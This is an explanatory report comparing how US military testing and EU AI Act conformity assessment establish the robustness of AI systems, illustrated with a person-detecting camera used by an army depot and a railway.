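# How Defense and Civilian Buyers Certify the Robustness of AI

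## What robustness and certification mean

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep performing adequately when inputs or conditions differ from those expected. It is hard to establish for AI because a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, and no collection of examples covers everything the system will meet in use. Before an army fields such a system or a railway puts one on its trains, someone therefore has to gather evidence of its robustness, and someone has to decide whether that evidence is good enough. Armed forces and civilian authorities have built separate institutions for this. The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025, mostly tests what it buys. The European Union works mainly through the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that requires suppliers of certain AI systems to meet a list of conditions before they sell them.

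The same product can go through both defense and civilian certification. For example, an army and a railway might buy the same camera system, which uses a neural network trained on labelled photographs to mark each person in view. The army uses it to watch the fence of a supply depot, and the railway mounts it on the front of its trains to trigger the brakes when someone is on the track. The army's system may have to detect people who are doing everything they can to hide, which the railway's system will almost never have to do.

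### Checking, accepting, certifying

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. If the specification calls for the camera to find a standing adult at 200 metres in daylight in 98 trials out of 100, testers run those trials and count the detections. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. A camera can pass verification and fail validation. For example, the specification may mention only standing adults, when people on the railway's tracks at night are often lying down. Or every passing deer may set off the alarm at the depot, so the guards switch it off. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, uses an ISO definition that ties validation to "a specific intended use or application". Under that definition, a camera validated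 for the railway still needs to be validated for the depot.

Test and evaluation is the military practice of gathering evidence about a system and judging it before and after fielding. It includes verification and validation and leads up to an operational test, in which typical users work the system under realistic conditions, including a simulated enemy. For the camera, ordinary guards would use it on a wet night while other soldiers tried to crawl past them.

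Conformity assessment is the civilian procedure for showing that a product meets legal or standardised requirements. It includes testing, inspection and certification, according to Electropedia, an online dictionary of electrotechnical terms. For the railway's camera, an assessor compares the design, test records and paperwork with requirements that legislators and standards committees wrote without any particular railway in mind.

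Certification has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary standard for this field, uses "attestation" for a formal statement that a product fulfils its requirements. According to the extract in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, an attestation by the supplier (the first party) is a declaration, and one by an independent body (the third party) is a certification. The standard has no term for an attestation by the buyer (the second party), such as an army's acceptance of a camera it has tested.

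Military documents use the word "certification" loosely. Manual 5000.101, on the operational testing of AI (Department of Defense, 2024), has only one sentence on certifications, which makes the programme manager (the official who runs the purchase) responsible for completing whichever ones the rules require. A later guidebook (Department of Defense, 2025) mentions "task-based certifications", which suggests approval for named tasks rather than for the product as a whole. Two cameras can therefore both be called "certified" when different parties have vouched for different things about them.

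### Two official definitions of robustness

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, governs AI across the US national security agencies and defines robustness. The nearest European counterpart is *Article 15* of the AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

| | NSPM-11, section 6 | AI Act, Article 15 |
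|---|---|---|
| Wording | Ability to maintain "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances" | System must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" |
| Conditions outside the intended ones | Expressly included | Not mentioned in the article |
| Deliberate attack | Not singled out; "AI security" has its own definition | Separate paragraph, under cybersecurity |
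| Level required | "A level", with no figure | "Appropriate", with no figure |
| Who must act | National security agencies | Suppliers of high-risk systems |

The American memorandum's definition closely follows one that NIST had already taken from an ISO/IEC specification, which described robustness as the ability to maintain "its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The memorandum changes "its level" to "a level" and adds a clause about conditions outside the intended ones. If the drafters meant the first change, a camera built for temperatures down to minus 20 degrees could count as robust even if it finds fewer people at minus 30, provided it still finds most of them. The added clause is less new than it looks, since NIST's 2023 commentary extends robustness to uses that nobody anticipated. Under that commentary, a system in an unexpected setting should also behave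 in ways that minimise harm to people, a requirement missing from the memorandum's definition. A train can do this by braking when the camera cannot see. The depot has no such safe default, because constant alarms and silence both help an intruder.

Article 15 requires robustness, but Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act never defines the term, which is new to EU legislation. They read Article 15(4) as covering unintentional causes of failure and Article 15(5) as covering intentional ones. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds included resilience to attack in "technical robustness". The European Commission separated the two in its first draft of the Act by moving resilience to attack to cybersecurity.

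American military usage does not make this distinction. The Department of Defense manual lists "robustness against adversarial inputs" among the measures of a model's performance. If an intruder wore a jacket whose printed pattern hid the wearer from the camera, an American tester would call that a robustness failure, while a European supplier could classify it as a cybersecurity problem. A buyer who asks the European supplier only for robustness results may therefore never learn of the failure.

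The two texts differ less on conditions outside the intended ones than the table suggests. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Vagueness* that one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, also refers to unexpected situations. Recitals guide interpretation but are not strictly binding, so the American text is still more explicit.

### Accuracy, reliability and security

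The Department of Defense manual defines an AI system's accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions over a specific dataset. A camera that correctly classifies 9,700 out of 10,000 photographs has an accuracy of 97% on those photographs. If they were all taken at noon in July, that figure does not measure how well the camera works at night or in winter.

Reliability is the probability that a system performs as required, without failure, under stated conditions. For the depot camera, it might be the chance of getting through a twelve-hour shift in the specified weather without missing a person or suffering a software crash. Robustness concerns what happens when those conditions change, though standards bodies disagree on where the boundary between the two lies. NIST treats them as separate but related properties. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality standard for AI, makes robustness a part of reliability,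 according to a newer ISO/IEC draft on neural networks.

The memorandum defines security as the protection of a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A thief who copies the camera's neural network breaches its security but does not change its accuracy, reliability or robustness. The patterned jacket is both a security problem and a robustness problem.

Improving one of these properties can also weaken another. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. It improves accuracy, but in some models it also increases vulnerability to attack. A buyer who selects on accuracy alone may therefore choose a less robust model.

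### Average loss and worst loss

Robustness has two mathematical definitions, and they can rank the same products in opposite orders. Let *f* be the camera's network, *x* a scene, *y* its correct answer, and *C* a set of possible changes to the scene, such as rain, glare, dirt on the lens or unusual clothing. The loss is 1 when the camera is wrong and 0 when it is right. E is the average over scenes.

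**Average loss** = E [ average over *c* in *C* of loss( *f*(*c*(*x*)), *y* ) ]

**Worst loss** = E [ maximum over *c* in *C* of loss( *f*(*c*(*x*)), *y* ) ]

Robustness can be measured against random changes to a scene, weighted by how often each occurs, or against the change that does the most damage in each scene.

Suppose testers take 1,000 scenes, each with one person in it, and produce 100 equally likely versions of each scene. Camera A misses the person in one version of each of 900 scenes and makes no other mistakes. That is 900 misses in 100,000 images, an average loss of 0.9%. But 900 of the 1,000 scenes have a version it misses, so its worst loss is 90%. Camera B misses the person in all 100 versions of 50 scenes and makes no other mistakes, so its average loss and worst loss are both 5%.

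Camera A is much better when the weather determines which version of a scene occurs, but B is better when an enemy chooses it. The 90% figure assumes that the enemy always finds the weak version. However, an intruder who can try only six different versions of each scene will still beat camera A in 5.4% of scenes, which is more than B's 5%.

The railway's average loss of 0.9% also depends on how the test weights each version. Suppose the weak version is dense fog in all 900 scenes. The test counted fog as one version in a hundred, but on a coastal line with fog a fifth of the time, camera A's average loss would be 18%, even though the camera is the same and no one has attacked it.

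Machine-learning researchers call resistance to this kind of shift natural (or non-adversarial) robustness, and resistance to deliberately constructed inputs adversarial robustness. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, so that images arrive in a form the model has not seen. Average loss is the usual measure for natural robustness and worst loss for adversarial robustness, but the pairing is loose. A railway may well want to know the worst that any single kind of weather can do, and most of what an army's camera meets is weather too. (Mathematical certificates of robustness, despite the name, have nothing to do with certification by an independent body: they are proofs that put a limit on worst loss for a defined *C*.)

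Neither figure is meaningful until someone has defined what counts as a loss and what belongs in *C*. Tamponi and colleagues call these the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what", and add that the tolerable drop in performance depends on the use. Their example of the first is a shop that accepts false alarms to catch most shoplifters. The railway can accept fewer false alarms because each one stops a train.

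Another limitation is that *f* is only the network. Nolte and colleagues observe that the AI Act regulates whole systems, while research mostly measures models. Article 15 names technical redundancy as one way to achieve robustness, and a train that carries radar as well as camera A might brake in time in most of the scenes where the network fails. The Department of Defense manual likewise directs testers to evaluate the model as integrated with the rest of the system. A worst loss of 90% is therefore a reason to examine the rest of the train's system closely, but it does not show whether the train is safe.

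### Who specifies, who tests, who accepts

A military buyer usually does all of this itself. It writes the requirement, runs the tests and accepts or refuses the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards). Under the Department of Defense manual, test organisations withhold an independent test dataset from the developer. They also help write contracts that give them access to the developer's training data and model. The army therefore tests the depot's camera for its own missions, on data it chooses.

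A civilian buyer usually relies on the supplier having already met a rule for market access. Under the AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before the product goes on sale. Depending on the product, the supplier does this alone or uses a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess products. A supplier that follows a harmonised standard, a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply. One assessment then serves every customer, including a small tram operator that could never afford a test range, but the camera may never have been tested on that operator's line. The standards will not close this gap entirely. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's research service, concedes that they may be unable to prescribe how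 to measure robustness for every system. The standards are also late, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, acknowledges in its preamble.

Both patterns have exceptions. A railway can write its own specification and run its own trials, and the presidential memorandum directs American agencies to adapt commercial AI where they can, so some products designed for civilian markets go through military testing.

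The AI Act applies only indirectly to the railway's camera. European Commission guidance lists an AI system that prevents train collisions as an example of a safety component. But *Annex I* puts the EU's rail directive in Section B, and the Act's requirements, including Article 15, do not apply directly to high-risk systems in that group. Under *Article 106*, the Commission must take those requirements "into account" when it adopts rail rules on AI safety components. Article 15 would apply directly to the same detector if it were used to detect people in a lift doorway and the lift needed third-party assessment, because lifts are in Section A.

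### The military exclusion, and the camera sold twice

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. Recital 24 explains that national security remains the responsibility of the member states and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in military operations. A camera sold only to armies therefore needs no conformity assessment under the Act, even if its errors could be dangerous.

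The word "exclusively" determines how the Act treats a maker with both military and civilian customers. According to the recital, a system placed on the market for both purposes falls within the Act, and the supplier has to comply. The army's own use stays outside the Act. The maker therefore prepares civilian evidence for the railway, which the army may read or ignore. The Act gives the railway no right to see the army's test results, though the army's tests may be more thorough, particularly on worst loss.

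Whether the exemption applies can change when a product changes hands. An army's use of a camera built for railways is exempt. If the army passes its depot cameras on to a police force, the exemption ends, because law enforcement and public security are not excluded purposes. The recital then makes the police force responsible for compliance unless the system already complies. A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, stresses that national security is hard to tell from public security in practice. A camera that guards a railway line against sabotage could plausibly serve either.

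## How military buyers test AI before fielding it

Suppose the army wants to mount the depot camera on the roof of a new armoured patrol vehicle to alert the crew whenever someone approaches. In the United States, a vehicle like this goes through developmental, operational and live fire tests before soldiers take it on patrol. Testers can find faults at every stage, but normally only one senior official, the milestone decision authority, can stop the programme.

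### From first test to fielding

| Stage | Who runs it | What it yields | Who can hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental test | Programme manager, with the maker's engineers | List of defects; measurements against the specification | Programme manager |
| Operational test | The army's operational test agency, which sits outside the programme office | Judgement on whether typical crews can do their job with the vehicle | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, by refusing the test plan |
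| Live fire test | The army's live fire testers | Record of what enemy weapons do to the vehicle and crew | The same Director, again by refusing the plan |
| Decision to field | Milestone decision authority | Permission for full production and fielding | Milestone decision authority |

Developmental testing is mostly verification, and the engineers return anything that fails so it can be repaired. Operational testing, such as a night patrol against soldiers who play intruders, is closer to validation. The manufacturer's staff may take part only in jobs they would also do in combat. In live fire testing, testers shoot at the vehicle and, if it contains AI, also try to deceive the model or corrupt its data.

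Federal law bars a major programme from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed its operational and live fire tests, but it does not require the system to pass them. The milestone decision authority can approve a system despite a bad test report, perhaps because the one it would replace is worse.

Buying thirty cameras for the depot fence would attract much less scrutiny. Live fire testing would probably not apply, because a fence camera is not a weapon and has no crew to protect. The Director would examine the purchase only if it were on the office's oversight list. The Department of Defense manual on testing AI would still apply, since it covers every acquisition route.

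### Why Congress made the testers independent

Before 1983, each armed service judged its own weapons with little outside supervision. A service that had spent ten years and several billion dollars on a vehicle had strong reasons to want a good result, and the officers who ran the test depended on that service for promotion. Critics in Congress complained that the services made tests too easy and reported bad results late or softened them.

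Congress responded in 1983 by creating the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The Director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense. The services still run the tests, but the Director independently approves the plans and reports the results. An early case was the Sergeant York, an army anti-aircraft gun that did badly in operational tests. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in 1985, after the army had spent about $1.8 billion.

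The Director sends Congress an annual report. Before a major programme enters full production, the Director also reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results show that the weapon is effective and suitable. A weapon is effective if typical users can accomplish their mission with it, and suitable if they can keep it working, which depends on reliability, maintenance and training. The Director cannot veto the weapon, but Congress can withhold money in response to the report.

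### Four sets of data

Manual 5000.101, which the Director approved in December 2024, applies this system to AI. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the camera's model does, and it does not cover generative AI. It divides the data for such a model into four sets. The image counts in the table are invented for the patrol vehicle example.

| Dataset | Use | Does the developer see it? | Example |
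|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The network learns from it | Yes | 200,000 labelled images from test drives |
| Validation | The developer tunes the training process on it | Yes | 20,000 images from the same drives |
| Test | Developer and testers measure the finished network on it | Yes | 20,000 more images, perhaps also from those drives |
| Independent test | Testers measure operational performance on it | No | 10,000 images that the army collected at other sites and in other seasons |

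(The validation dataset, despite its name, has little to do with validating the finished system.)

The fourth set, the independent test dataset, is necessary because developers can unintentionally overfit to a test they can see. If they try fifty versions of the network and keep the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck. The independent set therefore shares no images with the other three. The manual also requires it to represent real operations, draw on existing defence planning scenarios and allow for spurious inputs.

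This dataset mixes in-distribution samples, which resemble the training data, with out-of-distribution samples, which do not and therefore test robustness. Suppose 8,000 of the army's 10,000 images resemble the training images, and the camera gets 98% of them right. The other 2,000 show snow and blowing dust, and it gets 80% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 94.4%. With 5,000 images of each kind, the same camera would have scored 89%.

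The manual does not fix the proportions, but it tells test agencies to define what makes a test adequate. Its suggested measures include how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match the real operating environment. A buyer would learn more from the separate figures of 98% and 80% than from either average.

Even a good independent dataset contains only the conditions that someone thought to include. It also becomes a less reliable test with repeated use, because a developer who gets a new score after each retraining gradually learns what raises the score on the hidden images. The manual says the dataset should grow over time, which helps with both problems if the army keeps collecting new images. The programme manager and the testers together appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data.

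### The model, the vehicle and the crew

The manual says that testers "may" test the AI model alone but "must" test it as part of the complete system. Testing the model alone is quick and cheap, since testers can run thousands of images through it overnight to see where it becomes unstable. They also have to allow for chance in training, because training on the same images can produce a different network each time. If the maker retrains the camera's network, the old results do not automatically apply to the new version.

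Testing the whole vehicle can reveal failures that the network does not have on its own. For example, the maker may need to compress the network to fit the vehicle's small computer, and the compressed version may miss people the original found. The manual tells testers to consider this effect and to examine how the model interacts with other components and what happens when it is wrong.

When an army tests an AI camera that detects intruders, it also tests the crew using it. Testers measure the crew's workload, whether they can predict what the camera will do, and whether they notice when it is outside the conditions in which it works. Suppose the camera misses 5% of intruders. A crew that keeps watching might spot half of those, so 2.5% of intruders get past. A crew that trusts the camera and stops looking will let through the full 5%. Testing the network alone could not show this difference,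 because the network is the same in both cases.

Testers combine real vehicles with crews in simulators and computer-generated scenes to test conditions that are too rare or dangerous to stage. They first have to check that the simulation accurately represents the vehicle and its surroundings, because otherwise the results would show only how well the camera finds simulated people.

### Access, pass marks and monitoring

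The manual requires the programme manager to give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Access to the trained parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour, depends more on the terms of the contract. A tester who has the parameters can calculate which small change to an image would do the most damage, and so estimate the worst loss, instead of searching by trial and error and possibly missing the worst case.

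Some makers do not want to give this access. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked ten military organisations about one AI project each for an October 2026 report. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, mentions an air force response that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms.

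The manual requires each test strategy to include metrics such as recall, the share of people present whom the camera detects, and precision, the share of its alarms triggered by real people, but it sets no numerical pass mark. Each programme's requirements set the thresholds, and the developer may retrain the model until it reaches them. A single threshold for all military AI would make little sense, since a fence camera and a mine detector do very different jobs. But the service that wants the vehicle has a large say in its requirements, and can ask for a lower threshold when the camera falls short. The operational test partly guards against this, because it assesses both whether the vehicle meets its specification and whether crews can carry out their mission.

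Testing is meant to continue after fielding. The programme manager must list what would trigger new tests, such as a new sensor or a change in the threat. Testers support automatic alerts and ways to return to an earlier version of the model. They also help detect data drift, a gradual change in the camera's images that might come from new uniforms or an overgrown hedge.

Practice may be less consistent than the manual suggests. Three of the ten respondents to GAO's survey were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their AI's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The department counted 378 AI uses in February 2026, and GAO warns that its ten cases do not represent the rest.

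### Weapons that choose their own targets

If the army mounts a gun beside the camera, another set of rules may apply. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires an extra review for certain autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Whether the patrol vehicle needs the review depends on what the gun does:

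- With no gun, the vehicle is outside the directive.
- If the camera only points out people and a soldier chooses whom to shoot, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from the review.
- If the gun chooses and shoots down incoming drones to protect the vehicle, while a crew member supervises, it is usually exempt too. The exemption covers defence of crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and only when the targets are objects.
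- If the gun chooses people as targets and fires at them, it needs the review.

Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

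The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against adaptive enemies who take realistic countermeasures. If the weapon cannot keep to the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get input from its operator. The directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence. It lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability among the department's research priorities, which suggests that the drafters did not think they had those thresholds yet.

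The directive also requires a new review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, targets, intended environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. If intruders start wearing the patterned jackets and the army modifies the gun to cope, the old approval may no longer cover it.

Outsiders can learn little about how strict the review is. The department told reporters it could not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required annual reports on approvals and deployments, but these go to its committees. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense, a trade publication, thought the 2023 revision clarified the older directive and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits.

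President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. The choice matters because small changes in wording could move a gun like the patrol vehicle's from one line of the list above to another. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive also has no specific testing protocols for AI.

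The White House memorandum is a separate attempt to fill that gap. It gave the department (through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. It also called for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

Neither the revised directive nor the test methods appear to have been published by early December 2026. The department seems to have missed its deadline for the directive, which the memorandum required it to issue. The test methods may be on time, because the memorandum required the agencies only to submit them to two White House officials, with publication to follow "where appropriate". Some of the methods may be classified.

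### The cuts at the test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He argued in a memo, quoted in Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*, that the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

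The staffing figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the starting figure as 126. The difference may come from two directorates that the reorganisation abolished and GAO's table omits. One of them handled emerging technologies, so it was an obvious place for AI expertise.

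The cuts were uneven. The group that oversees land warfare, which would deal with the patrol vehicle, was cut from 19 posts to 4 and has recovered only to 5. The cyber group was cut from 10 to 5 and has recovered to 9.

The number of programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some of the 92 programmes removed had finished testing, the department had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided the rest no longer needed oversight. The drop therefore does not show how many programmes lost useful scrutiny because of the cuts. In GAO's interviews, which are better evidence on that point, staff said they now covered more weapons, often outside their expertise.

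Programmes could also bypass the office through the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track that skips many of the usual steps and was already growing. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on this track. Its staff warned GAO that the services could use fast tracks to avoid legally required tests. If the army bought the patrol vehicle this way, the Director might never see a test plan. GAO suggested that Congress consider adding these programmes to the office's legal mandate.

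Congress also asked the office to report, within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act, on how the reorganisation had affected testing. As of May 2026, the office had not sent the report.

### The AI strategy and the responsible-AI office

In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put speed first. It directs the department to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The department is also to use models free of supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military uses, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

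The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and it lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove obstacles. The board cannot waive the operational and live fire tests that Congress requires for major programmes. But Manual 5000.101 is the department's own rule, so the board could in principle waive its requirements for an independent test dataset or a plan for monitoring after fielding. The law would still require a test of the patrol vehicle, but the department could choose whether to keep the parts of that test designed for AI.

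The office that promotes responsible AI in the department is also short of people, with three of its ten authorised posts filled by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The office does not run weapons tests, but the manual relies on the department's responsible-AI toolkit, and each test strategy has to show that the system follows the department's ethical principles for AI. If nobody maintains the toolkit, testers have less to work with. A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems.

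The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to officials GAO interviewed. Four parts of the department said they had problems during that time that the council could have helped with. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the department agreed to both. But officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

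### Speed against scrutiny

The first argument for faster fielding is that while the army tests the new vehicle, soldiers patrol in the old one, which may have no camera at all. Even good test results will be out of date if an operational test takes eighteen months to plan and run and intruders change their methods every month. Early use in small numbers would expose the camera to real conditions, including ones missing from the independent dataset. Hegseth made the general argument in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

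But cutting tests can increase both kinds of risk in this formula. Acquisition risk is the risk of paying for something that does not work. If the army skips the night test and the camera fails at night, it has wasted its money and put the patrol crew in danger. GAO concluded that the staff cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". However, GAO did not identify any fielded weapon with a fault that the office would have caught without the cuts.

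Early use is also a poor substitute for some tests. When soldiers play intruders in a test, they know where they crawled, so testers can count every time the camera missed them. On a real patrol, the crew notices false alarms, but an intruder the camera misses usually leaves no record. Field data could therefore make the camera look better than it is, and retraining on those data would mostly correct the errors crews noticed.

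Whether early fielding makes sense depends partly on what happens when a system fails. An alert camera is a reasonable candidate if the crew still keeps watch, because its mistakes are often recoverable, but a gun that selects people as targets is a bad candidate. Faster testing is another option. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations that would bring testers into programmes earlier and have them test repeatedly during development, partly on digital copies of the weapon. The department fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. Earlier testing would still require staff, however, and the Director's office has about half as many civilian posts as before the cuts.

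### British practice

The UK Ministry of Defence published its main rules for military AI, JSP 936, in November 2024, a month before the American manual. The rules cover AI systems from the first plan to disposal, and testing is only one part of them. They turn five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022 into duties for project teams. One principle is reliability, which the ministry uses to include robustness and security. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer accountable for responsible AI.

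A British team would argue for the patrol vehicle largely through a safety case, which British military safety standards already require. A safety case is a type of assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For example, the team would claim that the vehicle is safe to use around the depot at night, and would then have to support that claim with test results, crew training and limits on use. This makes gaps easier to see than a list of scores does, since a reviewer can notice that a claim about night patrols is supported only by daylight images. But the team that wants the vehicle usually also prepares the argument, so it matters a great deal who reviews it.

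Britain has no statutory equivalent of the American Director who reports to Congress on whether each major weapon works. The Defence Safety Authority, an independent regulator inside the ministry, can order unsafe activities to stop, which the American Director cannot do. But its remit is safety, so a camera that harms nobody could satisfy it even if the camera misses half the intruders and is useless to the army.

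## How civilian AI is assessed for conformity

A lift maker, an aircraft manufacturer and a federal hospital could all use versions of the depot camera's software, since each may need a network that finds people or objects in images. The maker or the buyer runs most of the tests on these versions, and any outside assessor mainly reviews the results. No government test team would stage an attack on the software before use.

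The rules come from the EU's AI Act, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs, and from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies.

| Route | Who tests | Against what text | What the final document asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, self-assessment | Supplier | The Act's requirements, or harmonised standards where they exist | The supplier declares that its system complies |
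| AI Act, notified body | Supplier, and the notified body if it is not satisfied | The same | The notified body certifies that the documented system complies |
| EU civil aviation | Manufacturer, while EASA reviews and sometimes watches | Certification rules for that kind of aircraft or equipment | EASA certifies that the design meets those rules |
| US civilian agencies | The agency that will use the system, often with the vendor's help | OMB memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 | No certificate; an official accepts the risk of a particular use |

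### Which systems count as high-risk

Article 15 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and one of the EU safety laws in Annex I requires that product to be independently assessed. A system can also be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which lists areas such as hiring, credit, policing and biometrics.

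In July 2026 the European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. An AI system now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Suppose a lift maker sells three AI cameras. The first stops the doors from closing on a passenger, so it is a safety component. The second counts waiting passengers to shorten queues, so it is not, because it only improves service. The third holds the doors for people hurrying towards them. Even if the maker sells it as a convenience, it is a safety component if a fault could make the doors close on somebody.

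A camera on a port fence that reports only that someone is there is not covered by Annex III. If it also identified people by their faces at a distance, it would count as remote biometric identification, which is on the list. A supplier may conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons before sale and register the system.

None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. The regulation moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Its preamble gives late standards and late national authorities as the reasons. The regulation also removed machinery from the products to which the Act applies directly. Instead, the Commission must write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

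If a company lawfully sells one unit of a model before the start date, it can keep selling identical units without any assessment under the Act, as long as the design does not change significantly. A door camera that first goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years without being assessed. This gives makers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even when a better network is available. Suppliers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

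### What Article 15 asks of a supplier

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The supplier must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, it must also include the level of robustness it tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. For the lift, the supplier might write that the camera finds 99.5% of people in the doorway, and 97% when the lobby is dark or the lens is dirty.

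Suppliers of systems that continue to learn after sale must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. For example, if the door camera treated every closing that nobody complained about as correct, it could gradually learn to ignore walking sticks.

The AI Act does not specify whether 97% is enough. Tamponi and colleagues point out that, according to Article 15 itself, benchmarks and measurement methods are still lacking. A military buyer would set the figure in its requirements, but under the Act the supplier chooses it and must defend it to the assessor, who may be one of the supplier's own employees.

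### Self-assessment or a notified body

Article 43 determines who the assessor is.

| Kind of system | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III use other than biometrics | Software that ranks job applicants | The supplier alone |
| Annex III biometrics | Camera that recognises faces in a crowd | The supplier alone if it has fully applied harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body |
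| Annex I, Section A product | Door camera in a lift | Whoever the product's own safety law names, with the AI Act's requirements added |

Because there is no harmonised standard for robustness, the supplier of the face-recognition camera would currently have to use a notified body. That would change if the Commission issued common specifications, which are technical rules it can write itself when standards are missing. If the police or immigration authorities will use the camera, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

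Lift law already requires assessment by a notified body. Some other product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also followed standards or common specifications for all of the Act's requirements, including robustness. Because the standard is missing, some manufacturers would need a notified body they could otherwise avoid.

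A company that assesses itself under Annex VI of the Act confirms that its quality management system complies, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility and applies the CE mark. No one outside the company has to see a test result before the product goes on sale. Authorities can demand the documentation afterwards and fine the company if the system does not comply.

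Under Annex VII, a notified body audits the quality management system, reads the technical documentation and gets access to the training, validation and test data. It can ask the supplier for more tests, and if the supplier's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after exhausting all other reasonable ways to check the system. Its certificate lasts up to five years for an Annex I product and up to four for an Annex III use, after which the supplier can apply for renewal.

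Neither procedure requires an independent test dataset like the American military's. The Act requires test data separate from the training data, but the supplier holds both. A notified body that doubted the door camera's results could test it on new images, but it could also accept the maker's 97% score, part of which may be luck.

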